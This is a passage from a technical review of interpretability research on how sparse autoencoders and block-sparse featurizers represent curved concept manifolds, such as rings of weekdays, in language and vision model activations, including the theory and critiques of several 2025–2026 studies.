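The two theories also differ in how smooth the curve is. With exponential decay, the squared distance between nearby points grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$, which makes the full curve too jagged for Modell and colleagues' theorem. Keeping only the slow waves smooths it. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to reduce activations to a few dimensions before distances matched. Their own explanation is that similarity in meaning depends on much more than a single scale of dates or hues.

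Neither theory fully explains why the curves bend as much as they do. Modell and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions let later layers compute more functions of a value in a single linear step. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) investigates whether models also bend related curves to make them easy to compare.

### A circle without a computation

Word embeddings contain a circle of months even though they perform no arithmetic, so finding the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a circle of months but adds months in base 10. The theories do not show that such circles are unused, either. Engels and colleagues changed Mistral's answers by moving the representation of a day around the circle of days, an effect that word counts could not have established.

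A network can give a concept an orderly position without storing it well. In Prieto and colleagues' smaller autoencoders, words that the decoder could barely reconstruct still fell in the right cluster, such as medicine or astronomy, because the network placed them using the words they appeared with.

Co-occurrence also does not always account for all the structure that a language model learns. On Fu and colleagues' last-digit test, word2vec embeddings scored 29, while the transformer scored 85.

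The theories don't establish what lies between the points either. Karkada and colleagues' formula gives a position for every moment of the year, but the twelve months test it at only twelve points. Modell and colleagues' definition allows a concept to have only separate values, in which case its "manifold" is a set of separate points. Dates are stronger evidence for continuity. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 dates followed the predicted curve.

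## What sparse autoencoders do with a curved shape

An SAE has to reconstruct a ring or a curve from straight directions, whatever causes the concept to take that shape. For a circle, one can calculate the exact training loss for each way of doing this, and explain why training often favours many narrow latents over a few broad ones.

### A circle and n latents

Suppose the activations for one concept lie all around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE spaces $n$ latents evenly around it. Suppose also that only one latent may be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent, the best reconstruction lies $\cos\theta$ along that latent's direction, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. Each latent covers an arc of $\pi/n$ on either side, so the mean squared error is

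$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta = \frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

If two latents may be active at once, four latents can reconstruct the circle exactly. They point right, up, left and down, and every point on the circle is a weighted sum of one horizontal and one vertical latent. (Two latents would be enough if their activity could be negative.) More latents cannot improve this reconstruction, but they can lower a sparsity penalty on total activity. A point at 45° requires 0.71 of "right" and 0.71 of "up", or about 1.41 in total, whereas a latent pointing straight at it requires an activity of only 1.

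| Latents on the circle | Mean squared error, one active | Average total activity for an exact reconstruction, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

Both common sparsity constraints favour tiling. An SAE capped at 64 active latents must share them among everything the token represents, so tiling a ring with one active latent instead of two leaves room for another concept. An SAE with a penalty on total activity incurs a smaller penalty when the tiles are narrower. Neither training objective favours keeping the ring together.

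### How common shapes can absorb a dictionary

Every latent on a ring is a latent that cannot represent something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, a Goodfire study, modelled training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They rank the features by frequency and assume that feature $i$ is present with probability

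$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

so a larger $\alpha$ means that frequency drops faster down the list. If feature $i$ gets $n_i$ latents and then contributes a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it is present, the best dictionary minimises $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$.

A feature that is only ever on or off needs just one latent. If all features are like this, an SAE with $N$ latents finds the $N$ most frequent ones, and doubling the dictionary doubles the number found. On a curved shape, another latent may always help a little. Michaud and colleagues describe this with $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$, where $L(n)$ is the loss when $n$ latents represent the shape. The loss never reaches zero, and it falls slowly when $\beta$ is small.

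At the best allocation, one more latent would be worth the same wherever it went. This makes $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ equal for all features that have latents, and so

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta < \alpha$, the exponent is below −1, and the sum of these terms over all features is finite. The most common features then take up a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is $N^{0.7}$, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents represents only about five times as many features. If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features represented grows in proportion to $N$.

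A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, the most frequent feature was a manifold and all others were either on or off. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all tiled the manifold.

### Why the tiling may stop early

Whether this happens in practice depends on two unknown numbers. To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes. Hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

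Their estimate of $\alpha$ is harder to accept. They sorted the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 language models, by how often each was active. The slopes on a logarithmic plot were −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5–0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs on the safe side of the threshold. They also acknowledge that the frequency of latents is a poor substitute for the frequency of features, because tiling splits one common feature into many rarer latents.

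Their best evidence against the problem comes from artificial shapes whose points vary in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. On these shapes, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. On a circle, that is the four-latent solution. Real rings also vary in distance from the centre. On GPT-2's ring of weekdays, for example, the distance reflects how strongly the day is present.

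A plausible reason is that a latent in a ReLU SAE is active only when its reading exceeds a fixed threshold $c$, which for a point at radius $r$ means $r\cos\theta > c$. To cover 7.5° on either side at radius 1, as in a ring of 24, $c$ must be 0.99. At radius 2, the same latent covers 60° on either side, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. Narrow tiles therefore work at only one radius. The team found the same early stop with JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. They did not test TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ most active latents instead of using a fixed threshold. Tiling might continue in those SAEs, because the angle can determine which latents are most active at any radius.

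Michaud and colleagues also looked for latents with nearly identical directions in real SAEs. When 24 latents are evenly spaced around a ring, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Gemma Scope SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour that close. In the one SAE where the team examined these latents, the close neighbour was always dead, meaning that it did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. On the image classifier InceptionV1, a sizeable share of latents had very close neighbours, although these might be plain duplicates. The check would miss moderate tiling, since neighbours in a ring of ten latents have a similarity of only 0.81. The team leaves open whether real SAEs use so many latents on manifolds that they miss other features. They also do not know what effect ripples like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts would have.

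### Curvature and the error that remains

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how fast reconstruction improves with size in existing SAEs, using all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, which cover the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they fitted an exponent $s$, such that the error with 50 active latents falls roughly as (number of latents)$^{-s}$. In the three layers of the 2B model that they studied closely, $s$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Four times as many latents would cut the error by 15% in the worst of these layers and by 27% in the best.

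They then measured the intrinsic dimension and curvature of each layer's cloud of activations. *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of directions in which one can move locally while staying in the cloud. To measure curvature, they fitted one flat patch to a point's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, and recorded how much more of the variation the larger patch failed to capture. Layers with more curvature had smaller exponents. Curvature alone predicted the exponent of a left-out layer with an $R^2$ of 0.87 in the 9B model and 0.98 in the 2B model, compared with 0.74 and 0.82 for intrinsic dimension.

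Shape and depth change together through a network, so depth could explain the link between shape and the exponents. When whole blocks of neighbouring layers were held out, curvature and dimension together still predicted the exponents well (0.96 and 0.83), and no formula based on depth alone scored above 0.18. But the shape measures could not predict what was left over after fitting a flexible curve to depth.

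To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the differences in how fast the error fell as SAE size increased, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the differences in the error that remained at the largest SAE size, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat controls almost perfectly.

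The circle helps explain both results. With one active latent, the error on the circle falls as about $3.3/n^2$, because halving the width of a tile quarters the error. On a surface of dimension $D$, the width of a tile shrinks only as $n^{-1/D}$, so the error falls as $n^{-2/D}$. For 20 dimensions, which is typical of the layers the team studied closely, the error falls as $n^{-0.1}$. Curvature determines how far a tile of a given width departs from the surface.

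The same arithmetic casts doubt on the "wall" in the title, because the error on the circle goes to zero as $n$ grows, even with a single active latent. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that when only a few latents can be active, curvature leaves an error that adding more latents cannot remove. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they claim only that the error falls slowly over the sizes anyone can train.

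For most layers, Gemma Scope has SAEs in only two sizes, and the largest SAEs had perhaps a quarter of the training they needed, which could also flatten the curve. The measurements describe a layer's whole cloud of activations, to which thousands of concepts contribute, so they show that curved clouds are harder to compress but not how an SAE represents the ring of weekdays.

### What it would take to capture a shape

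Bhalla and colleagues looked at individual concepts. They first defined success. Let $m$ be the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains a shape, so that $m$ is 2 for a circle and 3 for a sphere or a helix. An SAE achieves *subspace capture* if one fixed group $S$ of at most $m$ latents reconstructs every point $x$ on the shape to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\,D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

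Here $z_i(x)$ is the activity of latent $i$, and $D_i$ is its direction. The same few latents are active everywhere on the shape, and their activities serve as coordinates.

A sparse autoencoder can instead use many more than $m$ latents, each for part of the shape. If hardly any of them are active together, Bhalla and colleagues call the result *shattering*. This is the cleanest form of tiling, as in the circle where one latent is active at a time. If several overlapping latents are active at every point and no small group accounts for the whole shape, they call it *dilution*.

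They prove that capture follows when these conditions hold:

- The dictionary contains $m$ latents whose directions span exactly the subspace of the shape.
- No two latents in the dictionary are too similar. Their greatest cosine similarity $\mu$ must be below $1/(2m-1)$, which is 0.33 for a circle and 0.2 for a sphere.
- The SAE already reconstructs the shape with low error.
- An idealised procedure, which picks the best-matching latents one by one, replaces the trained encoder.

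The theorem takes the right latents as given, so it does not show that training will find them. It also fits ordinary SAEs badly, because its proof allows negative activities and an SAE's activities cannot be negative. An SAE therefore needs at least three latents to represent a ring centred on the origin. The natural four-latent solution contains opposite pairs with a similarity of −1, which breaks the second condition if $\mu$ ignores the sign, as it usually does. An SAE that uses twice as many latents as the definition allows may still be representing a ring as efficiently as it can.

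### Donuts, spheres and Möbius strips

To see which of these outcomes training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from eight kinds of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each kind and placed each of the 48 manifolds in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make each of the two million data points, they added together four points from different manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs on this data with 512 latents, between 3 and 25 of them active at once.

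For each manifold, they picked the latents whose directions explained it best, turned off the rest and measured how much of the manifold those latents could reconstruct. This score was highest at about four active latents. With fewer, individual latents represented several unrelated manifolds, and with many more, each manifold had many redundant latents. So changing only the sparsity setting can move the same SAE design from one regime to another, which is the most useful result of the test.

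The best setting is puzzling because four active latents cannot represent all of an input, whose four manifolds together need about ten dimensions on average. By another measure, based on the patterns of joint activity described below, latents belonging to the same manifold separated most cleanly at 8–16 active latents, which fits the ten-dimension requirement better. The test was also easier because it involved no superposition by the paper's own definition. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available.

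### Five kinds of SAE on Llama

The main experiment used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays, years and the formality of a sentence. The team trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The types were standard SAEs with a penalty on total activity, JumpReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the cap on active latents to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. In Matryoshka SAEs, the first latents have to give a rough reconstruction without the rest. The team analysed only SAEs that explained at least 85% of the variation in the activations.

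The team concludes that none of the designs produced compact capture and that current SAEs are in the diluted state. As they added latents one by one, the reconstruction of a concept kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of its subspace, then levelled off. Some of the extra latents, perhaps a factor of two, are needed because latent activations can't be negative. The published curve is also an average over concepts and SAE types, so one combination could have done much better than the rest.

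Plots of single latents show this dilution. For weekdays, different latents respond most strongly in the regions around different days, and the boundaries of these regions depend on the SAE. A TopK SAE divides the space by angle, as expected from how it chooses latents, while a standard SAE divides it with straight borders. For hue and sentence length, latents respond over smooth, overlapping ranges, much like the ten latents for character count in Haiku. Neuroscientists call a plot of such a response a *tuning curve*.

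On prompts such as "The date is 1987", which covered 199 years, most SAEs instead learned some latents that were each active for one value of the last digit and others that indicated the decade. This code is efficient because ten latents for the last digit and 20 for the decade can identify 200 years with two active at a time, while simple tiling would need 200 latents to be as exact. The code also resembles the decimal circles that other studies found in this model, so the repetition every ten years may reflect the model more than any fault of the SAE.

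The last-digit pattern may come from tokenization. Llama's number tokens hold at most three digits, so the final token of a year, where the team read the activation, is probably just the last digit. A latent that responds to the token "7" would then be active for every year ending in 7, even if it didn't represent years at all.

### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE spreads a shape over many latents, one could try to find the group afterwards. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that this can fail in both regimes, because two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and latents on opposite sides of a tiled ring point in opposite directions. They instead group latents according to when those latents are active.

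Counting how often two latents are active together is not enough. Latents for Tuesday and Thursday might both be common in timetables and rare elsewhere, so over a large collection of text they would seem to go together, even though they are hardly ever active on the same word. To separate such effects, the team used the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It sets $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and gives each pattern of activity a probability

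$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The *coupling* $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ are active together more often than expected given all the other latents, and negative if less often. If another latent already indicates a timetable, the coupling between the Tuesday and Thursday latents should be negative.

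The signs of the couplings should also show which regime applies. Latents that jointly capture a shape have positive couplings, because they are active together. In a shattered shape the couplings are negative, because one latent excludes the others. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. A standard algorithm then sorts latents into groups with strong couplings of either sign, and the researchers check whether each group's activity has only a few dimensions.

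On artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group of latents the researchers had not been looking for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was. These results are promising, but the paper presents examples and no success rate.

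The comparison with other ways of grouping latents is limited. It used only nine latents, the top three for each of three concepts, chosen with the help of labels. Couplings separated the concepts clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Grouping by similarity of direction failed, but the test made that almost inevitable, because three latents spaced evenly around a ring have pairwise cosine similarities of −0.5. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem in Mistral by linking each latent only to its nearest neighbours, which can connect a whole ring step by step.

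Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem. They place current SAEs under dilution, which, unlike capture and shattering, does not leave well-defined groups. Latents that respond to several concepts make the couplings even less clear. They describe regrouping as "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* adds that the company was already working on new architectures for the task. Block-sparse featurizers came out of the same line of work.

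### Two senses of "faithful"

An SAE can reconstruct a curve accurately even though none of its latents resembles a curve. For example, 24 latents that each cover one section of a circle can reconstruct it almost perfectly. But if only one latent is active at a time, and always with equal strength, the activation vectors for neighbouring sections are no more similar than those for opposite sections. The order of the sections around the circle is preserved only in the latents' decoder directions, so people who look only at activations and labels, as most SAE users do, won't see it.

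The Llama experiments fit this description. Reconstructions that used more latents followed the original curves more closely, in straight pieces. When Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for days or colours, the shape was clearer if they projected activations onto the space spanned by the three latents' directions than if they used the latents' activities as coordinates.

They also compared different SAEs. The latents matched poorly, both in their directions and in their activity on random text. But on inputs from a single manifold, the SAEs arranged the points in very similar ways.

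An SAE with a good overall score may still not reconstruct every concept this faithfully. One that explains 85% of the variation could lose a faint curve entirely, since the curve might lie in the other 15%. Checking a particular concept requires looking at its reconstruction, as the team did for theirs.

### Unstable dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved shapes explain several known problems with SAEs. For example, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different latents. This can happen with a ring because rotating the set of latents that tile it by any angle doesn't change the error.

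However, the usual test for instability would not detect such a rotation. Researchers normally count a latent as reproduced if the other SAE has one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On a ring with four or more evenly spaced latents, every direction is within 45° of a latent, and the cosine of 45° is 0.707, so every latent would pass. Curved shapes can produce unmatched latents only if they occupy more dimensions or if the latents also mix in something else.

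In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues at T-Tech tested instability directly by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random initialization. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Silencing unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than silencing stable ones, even though the team silenced four times as many unstable latents to allow for their rarer activity. The automatic labels for unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

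The unstable latents differed between runs but spanned much the same space each time, which supports the geometric explanation. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. But the features in that plane were separate directions, with no curve connecting them. In GPT-2, the shared space also took up around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents. A space that large could contain many small rings, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

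The type of SAE matters more than a purely geometric account would predict. At nearly the same reconstruction quality, about 5% of latents were unstable in a TopK SAE and fewer than 1% in a standard one, even though both were trained on the same activations and therefore the same shapes. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%, which is consistent with the idea that a looser cap leads to redundancy. Gerasimov and colleagues say their mechanism is sufficient to cause instability but may not explain every case.

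Dictionaries may also be more stable than their reputation suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of nine sizes on two text embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. They explain this by proposing that SAEs find one-dimensional "atomic" features, starting with the most common.

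They also examined *feature splitting*, in which narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one. A latent for words beginning with "a" faded as the dictionary grew, then returned at the largest sizes. It did not fade when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Limiting the number of active latents too tightly can therefore split a feature even if it isn't curved.

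These results weaken the claim that instability is widespread, but they do not show whether features are curved. Peng and colleagues also use the threshold of 0.7. If a small SAE put four latents on a ring and a larger one put 24 there, each of the four would have a match above that threshold, and the ring would look like four stable atoms.

### Steering with one latent

The geometric explanation is clearer for steering. Imagine seven weekday latents evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, where we try to turn Monday into Tuesday by adding some of the Tuesday latent. Adding one unit gives a direction halfway between the two days, but the result is 1.8 times as far from the centre as any natural activation. Getting within 5° of Tuesday takes more than eight units, which makes the result about nine times too long. Switching the Monday latent off while switching the Tuesday latent on would avoid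 this, but it requires knowing that the two belong to the same circle.

We don't know how much curvature contributes to the disappointing record of SAE steering. Bhalla and colleagues steered between averages rather than with latents, so they didn't compare steering with one latent to steering with a group. They also cite *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark on which, according to its title, simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models. When a baseline is also a single direction, curvature cannot explain why it does better.

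### Labels that miss the whole

Tiling explains the complaint about labels better than it explains the others. In Goodfire's example, an automatic system labelled two latents on Llama's temperature curve "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is correct for its end of the curve, but neither indicates that the model has one ordered scale of temperature. The problem is more serious for the line-position latents in open models, whose labels described words and did not mention the count at all.

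A plausible label can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to geometry. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most latents did not reappear from run to run, yet the automatic labels could still score highly.

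## Methods that look for shapes instead of directions

Sparse autoencoders break up curved shapes because their unit is a single direction, so several research groups have tried larger units. One of the most thoroughly described methods is the block-sparse featurizer (BSF) from *Structuring Sparsity*, the source of the curve block in InceptionV1 and the lighting blocks in DINOv3.

### From a sum of shapes to a block

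Fel and colleagues derive the method from an assumption about how activations arise. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. They add that each manifold lies in its own flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, $b$. If $D_g$ holds $b$ perpendicular directions that span the subspace of manifold $g$, every point on that manifold has $b$ coordinates $z_g$, and

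$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds present and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

To decode an activation, one has to find out which manifolds are present and where on each of them the activation lies. Only the choice of manifolds should be sparse. A BSF therefore aims to minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}).$$

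Each active block adds a penalty of $\lambda$, however many of its coordinates are in use. Fel and colleagues show that this penalty gives the most probable code if each block is usually absent and, when present, is equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball. The penalty grows with the volume of that ball, so a block with more dimensions has to improve the reconstruction by more to be worth using.

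A ring of weekdays would fit in one block with two directions. The norm (length) of $z_g$ would give how strongly a day is present, and its angle would give which day it is. The two coordinates have no meaning of their own, because rotating the directions inside the block and the coordinates to match leaves the contribution unchanged. The norm does not change under this rotation, so BSFs use it to choose the active blocks. To see what a block represents, the researchers run PCA on its contributions and colour each image patch by its position.

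This is also why BSFs have no ReLU. A ReLU would make both coordinates positive or zero, so a block with two perpendicular directions could represent only a quarter of the ring.

No efficient method is known for finding the best set of blocks exactly, so the researchers built three approximations, all trained to reconstruct activations:

- The *vanilla* BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms.
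- The *Grassmannian* BSF also keeps the $k$ largest, but it reads and writes with the same directions, which must be perpendicular within each block. One learned number corrects the overall scale.
- The *group lasso* BSF shortens every block's $z_g$ by a learned threshold, which sets any block below the threshold to zero. Its training also penalises the sum of the norms.

### A test with known shapes

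Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the underlying shapes. They placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, spheres, helices and other curved shapes. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these shapes. The shapes' subspaces have nearly 240 dimensions in total, so they have to overlap, unlike those in Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data.

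For each shape, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence, then measured how much of the shape's contribution that block alone reconstructed. The three BSFs averaged an $R^2$ of 0.93–0.97. The ceiling was 0.99, calculated using knowledge of which subspaces were active. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per shape as the shape's subspace has dimensions, and its latents could be negative.

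The data fit the BSF's assumption exactly, so the test shows that BSFs can recover such sums but doesn't show that real activations have this form.

### Counting bits

Nobody knows the true shapes in real activations, and reconstruction error is not enough to choose between methods, because it always falls when the dictionary, the number of active blocks or the block size grows. Fel and colleagues instead compare methods by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit activations to a given accuracy, where fewer is better. The total includes the bits needed to name the active blocks, send their coordinates and send whatever error remains above the allowed level, plus a share of the bits needed to send the dictionary itself.

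Naming the active blocks takes the largest share of the bits. Naming $k$ of $G$ blocks takes $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ bits. With 4,096 blocks, each name takes 12 bits, so a list of 16 takes 192. The order of the list does not matter, which saves 44 bits and leaves about 148. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same number of directions has 16,384 latents, and 64 of them would be active. Each name then takes 14 bits, so the list takes 896, or about 600 when order is ignored. Using blocks therefore saves about 450 bits per activation, but only if the four directions in a block are active together. When a concept needs only one direction, the code still has to include all four coordinates for its block.

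The researchers chose the allowed error by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Performance on classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the error reached 20% of the variance, while depth estimation got worse above about 10%. At 20%, the Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and did best with two to four dimensions per block.

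These results do not measure the reduction from 600 bits to 148. Each comparison fixes the number of units and how many are active, so naming the active units always takes the same number of bits. Only the size of the unit changes, from one direction to several. Single directions do worse because there are fewer of them and they leave more error. The advantage of larger units also depends on the variant. For the vanilla BSF, the best block size ranged from one to three, and a block size of one is an SAE. Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any particular size, since the differences near the minimum are small.

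### How many dimensions a concept uses

A featurizer may give a block 16 dimensions when its concept needs fewer. To see how many a block uses, Fel and colleagues computed its *stable rank*, which is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 16 if it is spread evenly over all 16. The average stable rank levelled off at about three, however large the blocks were. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, and suggest that this reflects the three-dimensional scenes that images show.

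The figure of two to four dimensions depends on the measure, because stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. The curve block in InceptionV1 would have a stable rank of at most 3.4 on the synthetic curves, although its first four Fourier modes take up eight dimensions. An appendix to *Structuring Sparsity* also reports the *effective rank*, which gives weaker directions more weight. By that measure, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used around 10 of their 16 dimensions, and group lasso blocks used fewer than three. "Two to four" therefore fairly describes where most of the variation lies, but some concepts may need more dimensions for an accurate reconstruction.

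A block can also use three dimensions because it holds three unrelated concepts. That happened in the next study, on artificial data.

### Blocks that split and merge

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian BSF more severely in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They used similar artificial data, with 128 shapes and four per data point, and gave the BSF 256 blocks of three dimensions each. They also made a harder version of the data in which some shapes tended to occur together.

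| Method | Average $R^2$, independent shapes | Average $R^2$, correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped afterwards (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an SAE's latents after training recovers much of the lost performance, but it relies on which latents are active together, so correlations lead to wrong groupings. Correlations did not affect the BSF. The BSF's score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93–0.97 that Fel and colleagues report, perhaps partly because they gave each method's result at the best of many settings.

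Most of the failures were splits. A BSF tends to divide a shape between exactly two blocks, whereas an SAE cuts a curve into many short pieces. The two blocks hold nearly perpendicular parts of the shape, and only their sum shows all of it. The shapes that split varied across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Every shape ended up in a single block at least once, so none is impossible for the method. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every shape split.

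Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same shape at about the same time and grew more alike for a while, then became less alike. The researchers suspect that each block learns mainly from the data points on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. They admit that this leaves a puzzle, because two perpendicular halves reconstruct a shape best when both are active, but a limit of four blocks for four shapes discourages that.

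Their remedy is a selection rule called *Tournament Top-K*. For each data point, the featurizer goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest. It skips any block that overlaps by more than 0.1 with one it has already accepted, and the accepted block scores a win. Once the overlap between two blocks exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other. The rule needs two thresholds because, early in training, blocks that will split a shape can't be told apart from blocks that will soon diverge. Blocks that share a shape can no longer be active together, so each has to learn the whole shape. Their overlap then rises past 0.5, and one of them is excluded. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

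Merging was harder to fix. When every block has three dimensions, a single block can absorb up to three separate line segments. The researchers tried mixing block sizes, but all four selection rules they tested failed. Ordinary selection chose the three-dimensional blocks too often because their norms are larger, while dividing by the expected norm favored one-dimensional blocks. A mixture with each shape in a block of the right size would have reconstructed the data better than equal blocks, but training did not find it. Once a block has taken on a shape, moving that shape to a better-sized block would increase the error for a long time before reducing it.

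Merging also occurred in a block version of the crosscoder, which is trained on two models' activations at once. An ordinary latent is one number, so two concepts can share it only if they rise and fall together. A block has several numbers, and the decoder for one model can use some of them while the decoder for the other uses the rest. The crosscoder often put two unrelated concepts in the same block, one found only in the first model and the other only in the second. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

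These failures carry over at least partly to real networks. In DINOv3 and in CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks together to affect a chosen set of features. Merging could also affect the estimate of two to four dimensions, since a block with three unrelated concepts would look like one three-dimensional concept. Applying Engels and colleagues' reducibility test to each block could distinguish the two cases.

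### What the rival methods assume

Other methods with larger units differ mainly in what they assume about a single activation. Fel and colleagues ran two of them on their artificial shapes, then made each more like a BSF.

| Method | Unit | Assumption about one activation | $R^2$ as published | $R^2$ after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSF | Subspace | Sum of points from a few subspaces | 0.93–0.97 | – |
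| SMixAE | Subspace read through a rectifier | Sum of contributions from a few "experts" | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | Direction | Sum of a few directions | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | Region with its own centre | Point in one region | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for finding manifolds in language models, is the method closest to a BSF. It divides its code into groups called experts, each of which passes its information through a few numbers. It uses a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, and selects experts over a whole batch of activations. Removing the leaky ReLU and selecting experts separately for each activation accounted for the improvement.

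A *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA), the method of Shafran and colleagues (2026), instead covers activation space with many regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation, and assumes that every activation comes from one of them. Suppose one region is the horizontal axis and another the vertical axis. The point $(1, 1)$ is the sum of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but an MFA that gives both regions equal probability averages the two and gets $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its weights represent uncertainty about which concept is present, so they cannot represent both being present. When Fel and colleagues took the subspaces the MFA had learned and added their contributions instead, the score rose to 0.88. The MFA had therefore found useful subspaces but combined them wrongly for these data. Its assumption would be better for activations that do fall into separate regions.

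Two other methods depart from the standard SAE without using blocks. The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues (2025) still uses single directions, but it chooses them one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. Jerpelea and Ananthram object that this encourages latents to combine several features in a new way. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) proposed bilinear autoencoders, whose latents are quadratic functions of the activation. A quadratic such as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value everywhere on a circle centered at the origin, so it can describe the circle as a whole, which no linear function can do.

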